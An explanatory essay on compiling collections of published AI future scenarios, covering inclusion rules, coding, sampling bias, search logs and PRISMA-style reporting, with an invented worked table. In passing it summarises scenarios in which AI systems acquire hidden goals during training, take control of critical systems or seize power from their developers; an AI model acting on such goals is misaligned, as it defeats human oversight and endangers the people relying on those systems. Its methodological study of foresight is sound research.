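# How collections of published AI scenarios are built, and how sampling biases them

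## What a collection of AI scenarios is, and how sampling can mislead

An AI scenario describes how a future with advanced artificial intelligence might unfold, or the state in which it might end. Government offices, think tanks, bloggers, novelists and contest entrants all write them. A collection, or corpus, of AI scenarios is a set of these texts gathered for analysis, usually to learn which futures writers describe often and which they leave out. The findings depend heavily on which texts the compiler includes. A compiler who reads mostly one internet forum will find its members' favourite futures, and gaps wherever those members had no interest.

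Scenarios are older than the present debate about AI. According to *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on generating scenarios by computer, the oil company Shell made them prominent in the early 1970s. The paper follows Kahn and Wiener in defining a scenario as a hypothetical chain of events that draws attention to causes and to the points where someone has to decide. Khakee complained in 1991 that few techniques in futures studies had produced as much confusion as scenarios. According to *Defining scenario* (2018), later writers have repeated this complaint so often that readers rarely see it in its original context.

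AI 2027, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in 2025, is a single long story. In a summary that the user Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, its authors call it their "best guess" and say they drew on trend extrapolation, wargames and expert feedback. In the story, an invented American company, OpenBrain, uses its own AI models to speed up its research. In February 2027, China steals the newest model's weights, the file of numbers that makes it work. Over that year, the AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outdoing humans at every task. The authors treat this pace as roughly their median and think it could be up to five times slower or faster. The story has two endings, "Race" and "Slowdown". *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes only "Race" as realistic. US Vice President JD Vance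 read AI 2027, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five short scenarios set in 2030, meant to help civil servants test policies. The office says they are not predictions and gives no likelihoods. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on the same six uncertainties: AI capability, how widely access to AI spreads, security, adoption, labour displacement, and international cooperation.

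A third kind of scenario recommends a course of action. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes how the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". The word "scenario" therefore covers forecasts, planning exercises and advocacy, even without counting novels.

### Why compilers code scenarios

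To compare such different texts, a compiler draws up a fixed list of variables, such as the speed of AI progress, and gives every scenario a value on each. This is called *coding*. Each combination of values, such as slow progress with power in the hands of one actor, is a *cell*. Coding makes it easy to see which combinations are missing from the collection, because their cells in the table are empty. These gaps would be hard to find by reading a hundred stories.

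If officials test a policy only against scenarios that someone has written down, they won't learn how it would fare in a future that the scenarios omit. For example, the Government Office for Science's scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to more adoption, but the office acknowledges that high capability could coincide with low adoption if access is restricted or if legal and cultural barriers remain.

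Coding has its own drawbacks. The office's scores are relative to the present and to 2030, so a 1 for capability still means systems much stronger than those of 2026, while another author's "slow progress" may mean something weaker. Summaries also leave things out. The news outlet Semafor reduced AI 2027 to the prediction that humanity does not survive if AI progress continues unchecked. A coder working from that summary would record only one of the story's two end states. The number of possible combinations also grows quickly with the number of variables, so with enough variables any collection has gaps. Six five-point scales give 15,625 combinations, and five scenarios can fill at most five of them.

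Few people have coded AI scenarios across many authors. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) comes fairly close. It reviews 59 computer science papers from about a decade that build scenarios, and examines why the researchers used the method and how much they involved other people. But it classifies the studies rather than the futures they describe, so it cannot be used to look for missing futures.

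Governance documents show more clearly how a search for gaps works and how it can go wrong. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5. It then used the model to classify more than 950 laws, proposals and similar documents from the AGORA dataset. The risks with the least coverage included the welfare and rights of AI systems and the risks that arise when many AI agents interact. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Governance Map*, which uses the same dataset, warns that the documents are predominantly American and in English, and that most come from the federal level. The thin coverage therefore reflects what American federal bodies wrote, and the dataset can hardly show whether lawmakers in Brazil or South Korea neglect the same topics.

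### The vocabulary of sampling

Statisticians have standard terms for how a collection is drawn from the texts that exist. The *target population* is the full set of texts about which the compiler wants to draw conclusions, such as every AI scenario published since 2020. No complete list of such a population exists, so the compiler has to work from a *sampling frame*, which is the set of lists, databases and sites through which texts can be found, such as a forum's search page or a catalogue of science fiction. An *inclusion rule* is a written condition that a text must meet to enter the collection, such as describing at least one event set after its publication date.

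An *apparent gap* is a cell that is empty or nearly empty in the collection, whatever the reason. We call it "apparent" because the compiler sees only the collection, and the same cell may be well filled in the population they want to learn about.

A pollster draws people at random from a list of the population. Each person has a known chance of selection, so the pollster can estimate how far the sample is likely to differ from the population. Nobody draws AI scenarios at random. They form what climate researchers, whose modelling teams send scenarios to a shared database, call an *ensemble of opportunity*, a set made up of whatever people happened to produce and submit. The COVID-19 pandemic led to a similar ensemble. *The value of mass-produced COVID-19 scenarios* (Crawford and Wright, 2022) reports that hundreds of scenarios appeared around the world in 2020. The counts in such a set reflect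 who had the time, money and wish to write, so a future with forty scenarios is not more likely than one with four just because more people wrote about it.

The climate term fits AI scenarios only partly. Climate modellers submit their work to one place in one format, whereas most people who write AI scenarios don't submit them anywhere, so the compiler has to look for them. The resulting collection depends both on who happens to write scenarios and on which ones the compiler happens to find.

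Scenario writers also don't work independently. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published its own set of AI futures in 2025. Its description of the method names a 2021 story by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, as an early source of cues. It also lists Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, another AI 2027 co-author, among the experts who commented on drafts. Two sets of scenarios with shared advisers are weaker evidence of what people can imagine than two independent sets would be.

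### Four reasons why a cell can be empty

**A scenario may be missing because nobody has imagined it.** Compilers hope to find gaps of this kind, because a new scenario could fill them. One reason to expect such gaps is that, as Abdelwahed and colleagues point out, a typical scenario workshop has time for only a few factors and produces three to five narratives. Participants may also favour the futures that feel most familiar, or stick with the first assumption someone proposes. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that forecasting about human-level AI as a whole relies on a narrow set of methods and disciplines. They suggest that econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology could expose blind spots. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test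 whether historians, for example, come up with different futures.

Computers can list combinations that people overlook, but this has limits too. A board of six countries has fifteen pairs that might go to war, which makes 32,768 possible combinations of wars. The program of Abdelwahed and colleagues reached eight of these, because no chain of at most five permitted events led to the rest. Similarly, some cells in a table of AI scenarios are probably empty because the combination makes too little sense for anyone to have written the scenario.

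**Some scenarios are imagined but never published.** Official scenario sets come with unusually good records of what was dropped. For its earlier set, from 2023, the Government Office for Science took two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. Its analysts removed those that seemed implausible or incoherent and kept 13. Experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative, and the other eight never became narratives. The five chosen scenarios were not published until April 2025, so a compiler searching in 2024 would have missed them too.

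The Centre for Future Generations started from nine yes-or-no variables and all their combinations, 512 in number, and reduced them to about ten. One of the futures that it dropped has powerful AI models that anyone can download and no large-scale misuse of them. The authors write that they left it out "not because it is unlikely" but because futures with misuse are more relevant to policy, and because they wanted to keep the set small. A reader who saw only the finished scenarios might well take the absence for a judgement that open models always end badly. (The variable values printed next to this explanation seem to describe the opposite case, open models with failed safeguards, so anyone who codes the page should go by the prose.)

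A project's rules can also exclude some futures before the writing starts. The Government Office for Science leaves any policy intervention by the UK government out of its five scenarios, so that departments can use them to try out interventions. A compiler who checked the scenarios for British government intervention would find none, but couldn't infer from this whether British officials had thought of it.

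**Someone published it but the compiler did not find it.** The fault lies in the sampling frame or the search. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) covers futures presented in novels, films and video games, books by economists and philosophers, expert surveys, and workshops in which participants act out a future. Few compilers will search all of these. Avin warns that his own examples are "strongly biased by my regional, linguistic and disciplinary familiarity and preferences". He also notes that a work of fiction may not reach many people, and that attention goes mostly to the most popular works. A compiler who starts from lists of famous titles may miss a story about slow progress published in a small magazine.

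A collection may lack a scenario because the compiler found it but excluded it. Suppose the compiler includes only texts whose authors offer them as forecasts. This rule admits AI 2027 but excludes AI 2040 and the Government Office for Science's five futures, because neither work is offered as a prediction. Without AI 2040, the collection loses a detailed account of two rival governments agreeing to slow down, and the cell for that future may look empty. The rule is defensible if the compiler wants to study what people expect, but the compiler would be wrong to then report that nobody has described an agreed slowdown.

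The compiler has to check for each of the four causes differently. If the compiler excluded a scenario, a log of exclusions will show it. If the search missed it, the compiler needs to search more widely, perhaps in another language. If it was never published, the compiler can read methodology pages and appendices, or write to the authors. There can be no direct evidence that nobody imagined a future, so the compiler can only infer this by trying to rule out the other three causes, and the inference is no stronger than that effort.

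### An invented collection of 120 scenarios

The collection below is invented, so its counts are not evidence about real AI scenarios. It serves as a worked example from here on.

The invented example has two variables, which together give six cells. The first is the speed of AI progress, fast or slow. The second is who holds power at the end: one actor (a single company, state or alliance), many actors, or AI systems themselves. The closest real scheme is in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, which arranges five scenarios with ten endings by whether progress is fast or gradual and by whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI. Because that second variable concerns who builds the technology, it has no value for an ending such as the think tank's own "Loss of control", in which AI systems take over from the people who built them. The example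 therefore uses who holds power at the end instead, and includes AI systems as a third value.

The rows are five *source types*, the groups into which the compiler has divided the collection.

| Source type | Fast, one actor | Fast, many actors | Fast, AI systems | Slow, one actor | Slow, many actors | Slow, AI systems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 8 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 30 |
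| Forum posts | 10 | 4 | 20 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 40 |
| Contest entries | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 20 |
| Science fiction | 3 | 2 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Non-English sources | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| **All sources** | **22** | **28** | **39** | **9** | **18** | **4** | **120** |

Different types of source describe different kinds of scenario. Every contest entry ends with power spread among many actors. Forum posts and science fiction most often combine fast progress with rule by AI systems, while the non-English sources tend to describe slow progress under human control.

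## Deciding which texts count as AI scenarios

The table of 120 invented scenarios depends on a prior decision about what counts as a scenario, and that decision depends on the target population. Compilers of AI scenarios can choose from at least four populations, and an empty cell means something different for each.

The broadest population a compiler can choose is every AI future anyone has written down, including those in novels and forum comments. This choice lets the compiler ask what people have managed to imagine. Avin argues for looking this widely because no tool predicts the future of AI reliably, but many can widen the range of futures we consider and so spare us some surprises. If a category stayed empty, that would be a real discovery, because it would mean nobody had written about that kind of future. But compilers can cover this population least well, because nobody knows how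 large it is.

A narrower rule is to include only futures that their authors present as serious possibilities. This excludes satire and most novels, and it suits a collection meant to show what people who have thought about AI believe could happen. The compiler has to rely on what authors say about their own texts, though, and many don't say whether they mean them as serious possibilities.

A compiler might want to collect experts' views of the future. Published scenarios are a poor guide to these views because many experts never write one, so a survey would probably work better. Giving experts priority is also disputed. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) argue in *Anticipating Impacts* that expert foresight is prone to bias. They asked 119 people in the EU, including ordinary news consumers, to write short stories about how AI might harm the news.

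The last population is the scenarios that decision-makers read. It includes CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, because the Canadian think tank co-hosted the work with Canada's Privy Council Office. It also includes the four scenarios of AI governance that the OECD (2024) prepared. This population is small, and it shows which futures governments have had a chance to prepare for. A future that is missing here but appears in a dozen novels has already been invented and only needs to be put in a briefing.

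### Stories and combinations of values

Writers on foresight don't agree on what a scenario is. Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, note that the word can mean a future state or the developments leading to one. They accept both uses and also include forecasts, which Kahn and Wiener would not have called scenarios. The website worker-participation.eu has a stricter definition, which distinguishes scenarios from both prognoses and utopias and says a good one should contain surprises. By that definition, AI 2027, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), is not a scenario, because its stated goal is "predictive accuracy".

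*Simulating Policy Impacts* (Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) uses one of the narrowest definitions of a scenario. It must be a short story with a setting, a plot, and characters who have motives and goals, and it must have no separate sections, analysis or proposed solutions. The definition was part of the instructions to GPT-4, the language model that wrote the stories, because the researchers didn't want commentary to sway the people who later rated the stories. In one story, set in New York, an AI system called ODYSSEY writes the news, and a woman called Emily reads its report of a thriving job market while her brother cannot find work.

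The Centre for Future Generations, by contrast, chose its scenarios before drafting any stories. Its researchers picked nine yes-or-no variables from a list of 25 factors that might shape the future of AI, then chose among the 512 possible combinations of values. One of the nine variables is whether AI agents can speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold.

Neither the short-story definition nor counting bare combinations of values works well as an inclusion rule. The short-story definition would exclude AI 2027, which has dated sections and boxes of analysis, and the think tank's own texts, which open with lists of assumptions. The collection would then be mostly fiction about individuals, and the compiler would learn more about jobs and trust than about relations between states. If bare combinations counted, the collection could have no gaps, because a computer can print all 512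 rows. It seems reasonable to require that a text describe something about its future beyond naming the values.

Coders should also work from the finished text rather than the row it was written from, because the two can differ. The think tank's writers first assumed that an arms race between the US and China would end in open conflict. After reviewers suggested that it might settle into a long standoff, the writers added that as a second ending.

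A milder version of the narrative rule requires only a causal path, meaning some account of how the future comes about. Planners need this to see where they could intervene, and without it a coder often can't tell whether progress was fast or slow. But the rule would exclude entries such as "Personal Assistant AI" in *60+ Possible Futures*, a list of short entries that someone posted on a forum and extended with readers' suggestions. In that entry, every human has a superintelligent assistant and the assistants keep each other in check, but the entry doesn't explain how the world got there. A compiler who excludes it loses a future with power spread among many actors, and a search for neglected futures should include those that someone has named but nobody has worked out. I would therefore admit texts that describe only an end state and code the speed of progress as "unknown".

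### Limits on capability and time

Requiring a minimum level of AI capability excludes the many texts about slightly better chatbots, along with the newsroom story, but it is hard to decide where to set the minimum. A rule that texts must feature artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that matches humans across most mental tasks, would exclude futures in which AI progress stalls or people prevent AGI. It would exclude 22 of the 73 entries in *60+ Possible Futures*, including one in which world leaders agree a treaty against AGI and another in which economists make work on AGI too expensive by taxing catastrophic risk. It would also exclude the Centre for Future Generations' "Plateau", in which AI reaches technical limits and settles into narrow uses.

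Time limits favour scenarios with fast progress. If the compiler admits only futures set before 2040, AI 2027 qualifies, but "Slow take-off AI", an entry on the forum list in which AGI develops over decades or centuries, is excluded for its slow pace. Most other entries on the list have no dates. A limit is sensible in one respect, since a ministry can do little about the year 2300, but it also partly determines how many slow scenarios the compiler will find.

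Some texts would need to be split in two. In the think tank's "Loss of control" ending, for example, the main story ends in 2032 and an epilogue continues to 2196.

### Predictions, explorations and recommendations

Börjeson and colleagues classify scenarios by what the user wants to know. Predictive scenarios address what will happen, explorative scenarios what can happen, and normative scenarios how to reach a given target. According to FoAM's notes on scenario methods, they divide predictive scenarios into forecasts and what-if scenarios, explorative ones into external and strategic scenarios, and normative ones into preserving and transforming scenarios. A preserving scenario has a target that people can reach within existing structures, while a transforming scenario's target requires changing them.

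AI 2027 is predictive, and AI 2040, which sets out a plan for delaying superintelligence, is normative. The Centre for Future Generations' set is explorative. Its authors considered giving likelihoods but decided against it. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), the paper version of the set, describes the aim as clarifying how assumptions lead to different policy problems.

Counts are easier to interpret if a collection admits only forecasts or only recommendations. Twenty forecasts of an international agreement would suggest that people expect one, while twenty recommendations would suggest that they want one. The argument against this restriction is that intent is often mixed. AI 2027's "Race" ending was written without aiming for any particular outcome, and "Slowdown" was then added to show a more hopeful one. In the forum list, readers are asked both how likely each future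 is and which ones they would like to make more likely.

In *An updated scenario typology*, van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues argue that existing typologies fail to capture how varied scenarios are. Their own also classifies scenarios by how people made them and how complex they are. The three categories of Börjeson and colleagues will probably do for most collections, provided that the coder records intent separately for each ending and doesn't use it to exclude texts.

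### Why a plausibility rule is circular

Many compilers will want to leave out futures that could not happen, which is a problem if they are looking for neglected futures. Writers neglect some futures because they find them implausible. A compiler who has read the same texts and talked to the same people will tend to share that judgement and remove the few descriptions that exist. The compiler then reports that nobody has described these futures, when in fact the exclusion rule removed the descriptions.

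The Centre for Future Generations designed scenarios rather than collecting them, but its method shows how many scenarios a single judgement can exclude. It used nine yes-or-no variables, which give 512 combinations, and dropped every combination in which the US and China race for AI supremacy before AI can automate AI research. This rule fixes two of the variables, so it removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. The Centre reasoned that AI would probably not become a national security priority without the rapid gains that automation brings. But governments might race because they expect such gains, even if the gains never come.

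The authors also dropped combinations that had a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China and no international safety agreement, because they took the first two to be incompatible. They define a narrow lead as the top American developer being less than a year ahead of the top Chinese one, which is literally also true if the American developer is behind. Read that way, the rule would also remove a future in which a Chinese company leads everyone by a year or more. This may be a wording mistake, since they define the same variable differently elsewhere on the page. They acknowledge that people judge plausibility differently, and they asked 20 experts to look for blind spots.

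Disagreement about plausibility can even lead a compiler to include only part of a document. The commentary from MIRI refers to "wildly optimistic miracles" in the "Slowdown" ending of AI 2027. A compiler who agreed would exclude that ending and keep the rest.

Replacing the judgement with a number doesn't help much. *60+ Possible Futures* is open to any suggestion that doesn't overlap much with existing entries and that has, by its author's estimate, at least a 0.01% chance of happening. Even this low threshold penalises detail. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalls giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the specific goals that the AI systems have in the story, and says that any individual detail will be unlikely. A story with six independent details, each with a 20% chance, would have about a 0.006% chance of getting all six right and would fail the test,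 while a one-line entry about the same future could pass.

A plausibility rule is still useful, because without one the collection fills up with texts that planners can't use. Even the forum list, which has a rule, includes "Sabotage by Aliens", in which all computers melt into green goo shortly before humanity reaches AGI. Such texts take time to code and can hide gaps in the collection. If the only scenario in a cell of the table depends on aliens, the cell is filled, but a civil servant who needs a scenario of that kind still has no usable one.

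Someone has to judge plausibility, but not necessarily before the texts go in. The compiler can admit any future that its author presents as possible, ask several people to rate it after coding, and report the gaps both with and without the low-rated texts. Such ratings are feasible. Barnett and colleagues had 234 people rate their stories, and the original versions averaged 3.94 out of 5 for plausibility. Readers may overrate vivid stories, though, because added detail can make a future seem more likely even though it makes that future less probable.

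A compiler who doesn't require scenarios to be plausible may still collect texts that were written under that requirement. Kieslich and colleagues told their participants that stories should be creative, specific, believable and plausible, and offered a £2 bonus for the best tenth. This gave participants a small financial reason to leave out strange ideas.

### Documents, scenarios and branches

The compiler also has to decide what to count. A document can contain several scenarios, and a scenario can split into *branches*, which share an opening but end differently. The table counts the documents, scenarios and branches for three works. It treats each entry on the forum list as a scenario with a single branch.

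| Work | Documents | Scenarios | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Centre for Future Generations' set | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| *60+ Possible Futures* | 1 | 73 | 73 |
| **Total** | **3** | **79** | **85** |

The forum list, one person's brainstorm, makes up a third of the documents, 92% of the scenarios and 86% of the branches. If the compiler counts scenarios, the list gets 73 times the weight of a book-length forecast.

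Authors don't use these units consistently either. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, titles its set "Five possible scenarios" but elsewhere advertises "10 thought-provoking visions". The same set exists as a website and as a paper, so a careless compiler who counts documents would enter it twice.

Near-duplicates are harder to handle. The forum list has separate entries for conscious and non-conscious versions of an AI that turns everyone into paperclips. This difference may matter a great deal to a philosopher, but both entries belong in the same cell of the invented table. The list's author was not consistent about such cases. When a reader suggested "Transcendent AI", which retreats into unknown physics and leaves humanity alone, the author replied that it was close enough to "Far far away AI", which leaves for another galaxy, yet the list includes both.

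Stories written by language models make this worse. Barnett and colleagues kept 117 pairs of stories, each made up of an original and a GPT-4 rewrite that assumes a transparency law has passed. The rewritten newsroom story keeps Emily, her brother and ODYSSEY, and the main change is a label on the article. Adding all 234 stories would nearly triple the invented collection of 120.

The branch is the best unit for finding gaps, because two endings of one story can belong in different cells. In one ending of the think tank's "Take-off", AI systems still broadly serve human welfare, and in the other they seize power. The compiler should also record which document and which opening each branch comes from, because ten branches by the same four authors are not independent. Documents or authors are the better unit for studying who writes AI scenarios.

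### Eight texts under three rules

The effect of these choices is easiest to see with real texts. Consider three rules, each of which adds conditions to the one before:

- **Broad:** the text describes events or an end state later than its publication date, and it tells the reader what becomes of AI.
- **Middle:** the author also presents this future as a real possibility or a goal, explains how it comes about, and gives AI an effect on at least a whole country.
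- **Strict:** the text is also a dated forecast of AI at or above human level, and its main events still lie ahead in October 2026.

The eight texts include the OECD's four scenarios and "What 2026 looks like", the 2021 story by Kokotajlo from which the Centre for Future Generations took early cues. The OECD's scenarios come from a grid with two dimensions, "safety and responsibility" and "inclusion and access". One scenario achieves both, one achieves neither, and the other two achieve one at the expense of the other. According to *Musings on scenario forecasting and AI*, a forum post, Kokotajlo's story correctly anticipated chatbots and several other developments.

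| Text | Broad | Middle | Strict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Dated forecast that goes beyond human level |
| AI 2040 | Yes | Yes | No | Recommendation, not a forecast |
| Government Office for Science, five scenarios for 2030 | Yes | Yes | No | Meant for testing policies, not predicting |
| Centre for Future Generations' set | Yes | Yes | No | Explorative, with no likelihoods |
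| OECD, four governance scenarios | Yes | Yes | No | Covers a grid of possibilities |
| "What 2026 looks like" | Yes | Yes | No | Its dates have almost passed |
| *60+ Possible Futures* | Yes | In part | No | Only some entries explain how the future comes about |
| Newsroom story from Barnett and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Follows one news outlet and its readers |

All eight documents pass the broad rule, and one passes the strict rule. If AI 2040 and the newsroom story count as one branch each, the broad rule keeps 97 branches and the strict rule keeps 2. The middle rule keeps 23, plus however many entries on the forum list explain their path. For example, "Successful Treaty" would pass because it describes how world leaders recognise the danger, negotiate and then enforce a limit on computing power, but "Personal Assistant AI" would fail because it doesn't explain its path.

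A text can fail the strict rule for reasons unrelated to how advanced its AI is. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* quotes one of the British scenarios, in which AI systems picked up hidden goals during training and now have significant control over critical systems. The scenario is close in subject to AI 2027, but it is not a forecast.

The strict rule also leaves every cell for slow progress empty, since the only text it keeps is a forecast of very fast progress. It excludes the "Plateau" scenario, which describes a slow future at length. The broad rule admits too much. Three quarters of its branches come from the forum list, and it would also admit many of the novels on the research group AI Impacts' fiction list.

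For most purposes, it makes sense to collect texts under the broad rule and record which of the further conditions each branch meets. The compiler can later select the middle or strict set and recalculate the gaps, whereas someone who starts with the strict rule has to search again for what it left out. Using the broad rule takes more work, because the compiler has to find and code texts that may never be used. A compiler with little time could start from the middle rule and log the texts it excludes.

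## Searching for reports, papers and forum posts

Once the inclusion rule is settled, the compiler has to find the texts that meet it. The best-tested procedure comes from systematic reviews, which are mostly medical and try to find every study on a question. Reviewers list the places they will search and the terms they will use, run the searches, and follow up the references in what they find. They then remove duplicates, check each remaining text against the inclusion rule, and record the reason for each rejection.

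PRISMA, short for Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses, is the usual standard for describing such a search. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) sets out the current version, a checklist of 27 items. Reviewers who follow it name every database, website and organisation they searched, and give the date of the last search and the full search terms for each. They report how many people screened each text, whether the screeners worked independently, and how many texts remained after each stage, ideally in a flow diagram. They also cite texts that nearly qualified and explain why they excluded them, which is especially useful in a search for missing futures.

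PRISMA covers only how reviewers report their work, so a compiler can follow it fully and still search badly. Page and colleagues wrote it mainly for reviews of health treatments, though they say many of its items suit other subjects. The items on sources, search terms and exclusions are easy to apply to AI scenarios, unlike those on measuring treatment effects.

### What journal databases miss

Sarma and colleagues reviewed forecasts of AGI for RAND. They say their report is not a systematic review and that a more systematic one would be valuable. Three reviews of related subjects give some idea of what a database search would find.

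To collect their 59 papers, Barnett and colleagues searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). They noticed that the library lacked the 2024 proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society (AIES), although it held earlier years. They searched the conference's website with the same terms and found four more records, two of which ended up among the 59. They noticed the gap because they knew the conference, and might well have missed it in an unfamiliar field.

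McLean, Read and colleagues (2021), in *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, searched the ACM library and two databases that cover many disciplines, Scopus and Web of Science. They found 136 records, including 39 duplicates. Screening left 11 articles, whose reference lists led to five more, for a total of 16. That is very few for a subject people had argued about for years, but they accepted only peer-reviewed journal articles in English. They excluded conference papers, preprints and *grey literature*, meaning reports, posts and papers published outside journals and commercial publishers. They also excluded books, which ruled out Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence, although their introduction cites it repeatedly. These rules suited their purpose, which was to see how much formal research existed, but would not suit someone who wanted to know which risks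 people had thought of.

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) started from a much larger pool of 1,781 documents. Removing duplicates left 1,452, and screening reduced these to 112 and then 86. The researchers accepted reports and working papers but excluded blogs, websites and magazines, partly because they wanted the academic view and partly because they had not found such sources useful.

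| Review | Where the reviewers searched | Records found | Texts kept | Some of what the rules excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and colleagues | ACM library, AIES website | 555 | 59 | Short papers, book chapters, workshop proposals |
| McLean and colleagues | Scopus, Web of Science, ACM library | 136, plus 18 candidates from reference lists | 16 | Books, preprints, conference papers, grey literature |
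| *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* | Scopus, Web of Science, MyHein | 1,781 | 86 | Blogs, podcasts, websites, magazines, newspapers |

All three reviews also excluded texts in other languages, which need searches of their own.

None of these reviews would have found AI 2027, because it is a website. According to Sarma and colleagues, most work on forecasting AGI appears on research organisations' blogs, discussion forums and prediction platforms, and some of it is highly influential. One of their examples is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive, which they cite from the forum LessWrong. Authors probably avoid journals partly because publication is slow. McLean and colleagues searched in August 2020, and their article came out in August 2021. With the same delay, a scenario about the next two years would be half over before it was published.

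The compiler therefore has to search the websites of think tanks, government offices and AI companies one by one. Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026), for instance, contains four scenarios with titles such as "Algorithms in the shadows" and is on a Canadian government website. A compiler who has never heard of the organisation won't look there. Lists of foresight units and AI institutes help, but the people who compiled them may have missed some organisations too.

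### Search terms and the search log

Writers have no agreed name for AI scenarios. Searching titles for "AI scenarios" would find the British government's set but not AI 2027, "What 2026 looks like" or *60+ Possible Futures*. Barnett and colleagues used twelve phrases, including "speculative design" and "what-if scenario". Their published list omits "scenario planning", although they name it in their introduction as an area that researchers may overlook. McLean and colleagues searched for "technological explosion" but discuss an "intelligence explosion" in their introduction. Such slips are easy to miss in one's own list. Researchers can test a search by collecting a dozen texts that certainly belong, planning the search without them, and checking whether it finds them.

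Broad search terms also return many irrelevant records. Barnett and colleagues rejected 436 of their 555 records after reading the abstracts, and 183 of those used "scenario" only in another sense, such as a situation in which engineers test a self-driving car.

The risk taxonomy paper tested two sets of search terms. The first accepted documents containing both "systemic" and "risk", or similar pairs of words, and the second required phrases such as "systemic risk". Three people judged up to 200 titles per database for each set. They found 13.4% of the titles relevant with the first set and 24.8% with the second, and the paper used the second. The test shows how many irrelevant results each set would return, but gives little indication of how many relevant documents each would miss. For example, the second set could miss a paper on "the risk of systemic collapse", which contains both words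 but not the phrase. Someone looking for gaps should probably accept more irrelevant results to miss fewer texts.

*PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues, 2021) adds 16 items on searching to PRISMA. Reviewers who follow it copy in their search terms exactly as they ran them, give the date and number of records for each source, and describe any browsing of websites. Few searches meet this standard fully. Rethlefsen and colleagues note that even when a librarian is a co-author, only 64% of reviews include a reproducible search.

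A log for AI scenarios also needs columns for the order in which results appeared and how many the compiler read. The entries below are invented.

| Date | Source | Search | Order | Found | Read | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2026 | Scopus | "AI scenario" or "AI futures" | Newest first | 640 | 640 | 7 |
| 2 October 2026 | A forum | "superintelligence" | Most votes first | 2,300 | 200 | 31 |
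| 5 October 2026 | A think tank's website | Browsed the list of publications | Newest first | 85 | 85 | 2 |

### Forum votes and reference lists

The forum search in this log is seriously flawed because the compiler read only the 200 highest-voted posts out of 2,300. Posts that bore or annoy members rank low, so this method tends to miss futures the community finds uninteresting, which are the ones a compiler looking for gaps most needs. The compiler would do better to list the posts by date and read all of them.

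If that is too much work, they can draw posts at random from the full list. This is one of the few places where a compiler of AI scenarios can take a proper random sample. The sample gives a fair idea of what is common on the forum, but it can miss rare futures. Suppose five of the 2,300 posts describe a certain future and the compiler reads a random tenth. The chance that the sample contains none of the five is about 0.9⁵, or 59%.

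Following references finds texts that search terms miss. McLean and colleagues found five of their 16 articles this way. The compiler can work back to the texts a scenario cites and forward to later texts that cite it. On forums, links in the comments serve the same purpose. But references lead mostly to well-known texts, and where authors cite their friends, the compiler may find only that group's work.

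### Pages that change, disappear or never appear

Web pages may change more after publication than journal articles do. *60+ Possible Futures* has grown with readers' suggestions, so the count of 73 entries holds only for a particular copy. Addresses also change. Sarma and colleagues list Tom Davidson's 2023 report on the speed of AI progress as published by the funder Open Philanthropy, but the address they give is on the website of Coefficient Giving.

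For this reason the compiler should save a copy of every text on the day they find it, record its address and the date, and code from that copy. They can also ask a public web archive to store the page, so that others can check it. A *hash*, a short code calculated from a file's contents, will show whether anyone has later altered the saved copy. Interactive pages need more care. In *Advanced AI possible futures*, the web version of the Centre for Future Generations' set, readers click on cards to open each scenario and its two endings. Automatic copying may save the cards without the stories, so someone should open the saved file and check that it contains all ten endings.

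For a few pages that have no date, Sarma and colleagues give the day on which they looked at the page, which shows that the text existed by then. An archived copy may show that it existed earlier, and the latest real event that the text mentions gives the earliest date it could have been finished, so the compiler can record a range. The date of writing should have its own column, because a coder who saw only the 2025 publication date of the Government Office for Science's 2023 scenarios would think that their authors had ignored two years of progress in AI.

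The whole search also needs a *cut-off date*, after which no new text or revision counts. Barnett and colleagues included papers published up to 31 January 2025. Without a common cut-off, a compiler who searched journals in June and forums in October might find that only forum members had responded to the events of the summer. Databases take time to add new papers, so it's sensible to run the final searches some weeks after the cut-off and keep any later texts in a separate list for the next edition.

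No search will find scenarios that companies and governments keep confidential. Sarma and colleagues used neither classified assessments nor proprietary information from AI laboratories, and most compilers will be in the same position. Compilers who write to these organisations may at least learn that a confidential set of scenarios exists, and its existence is worth recording even though they can't code the scenarios.

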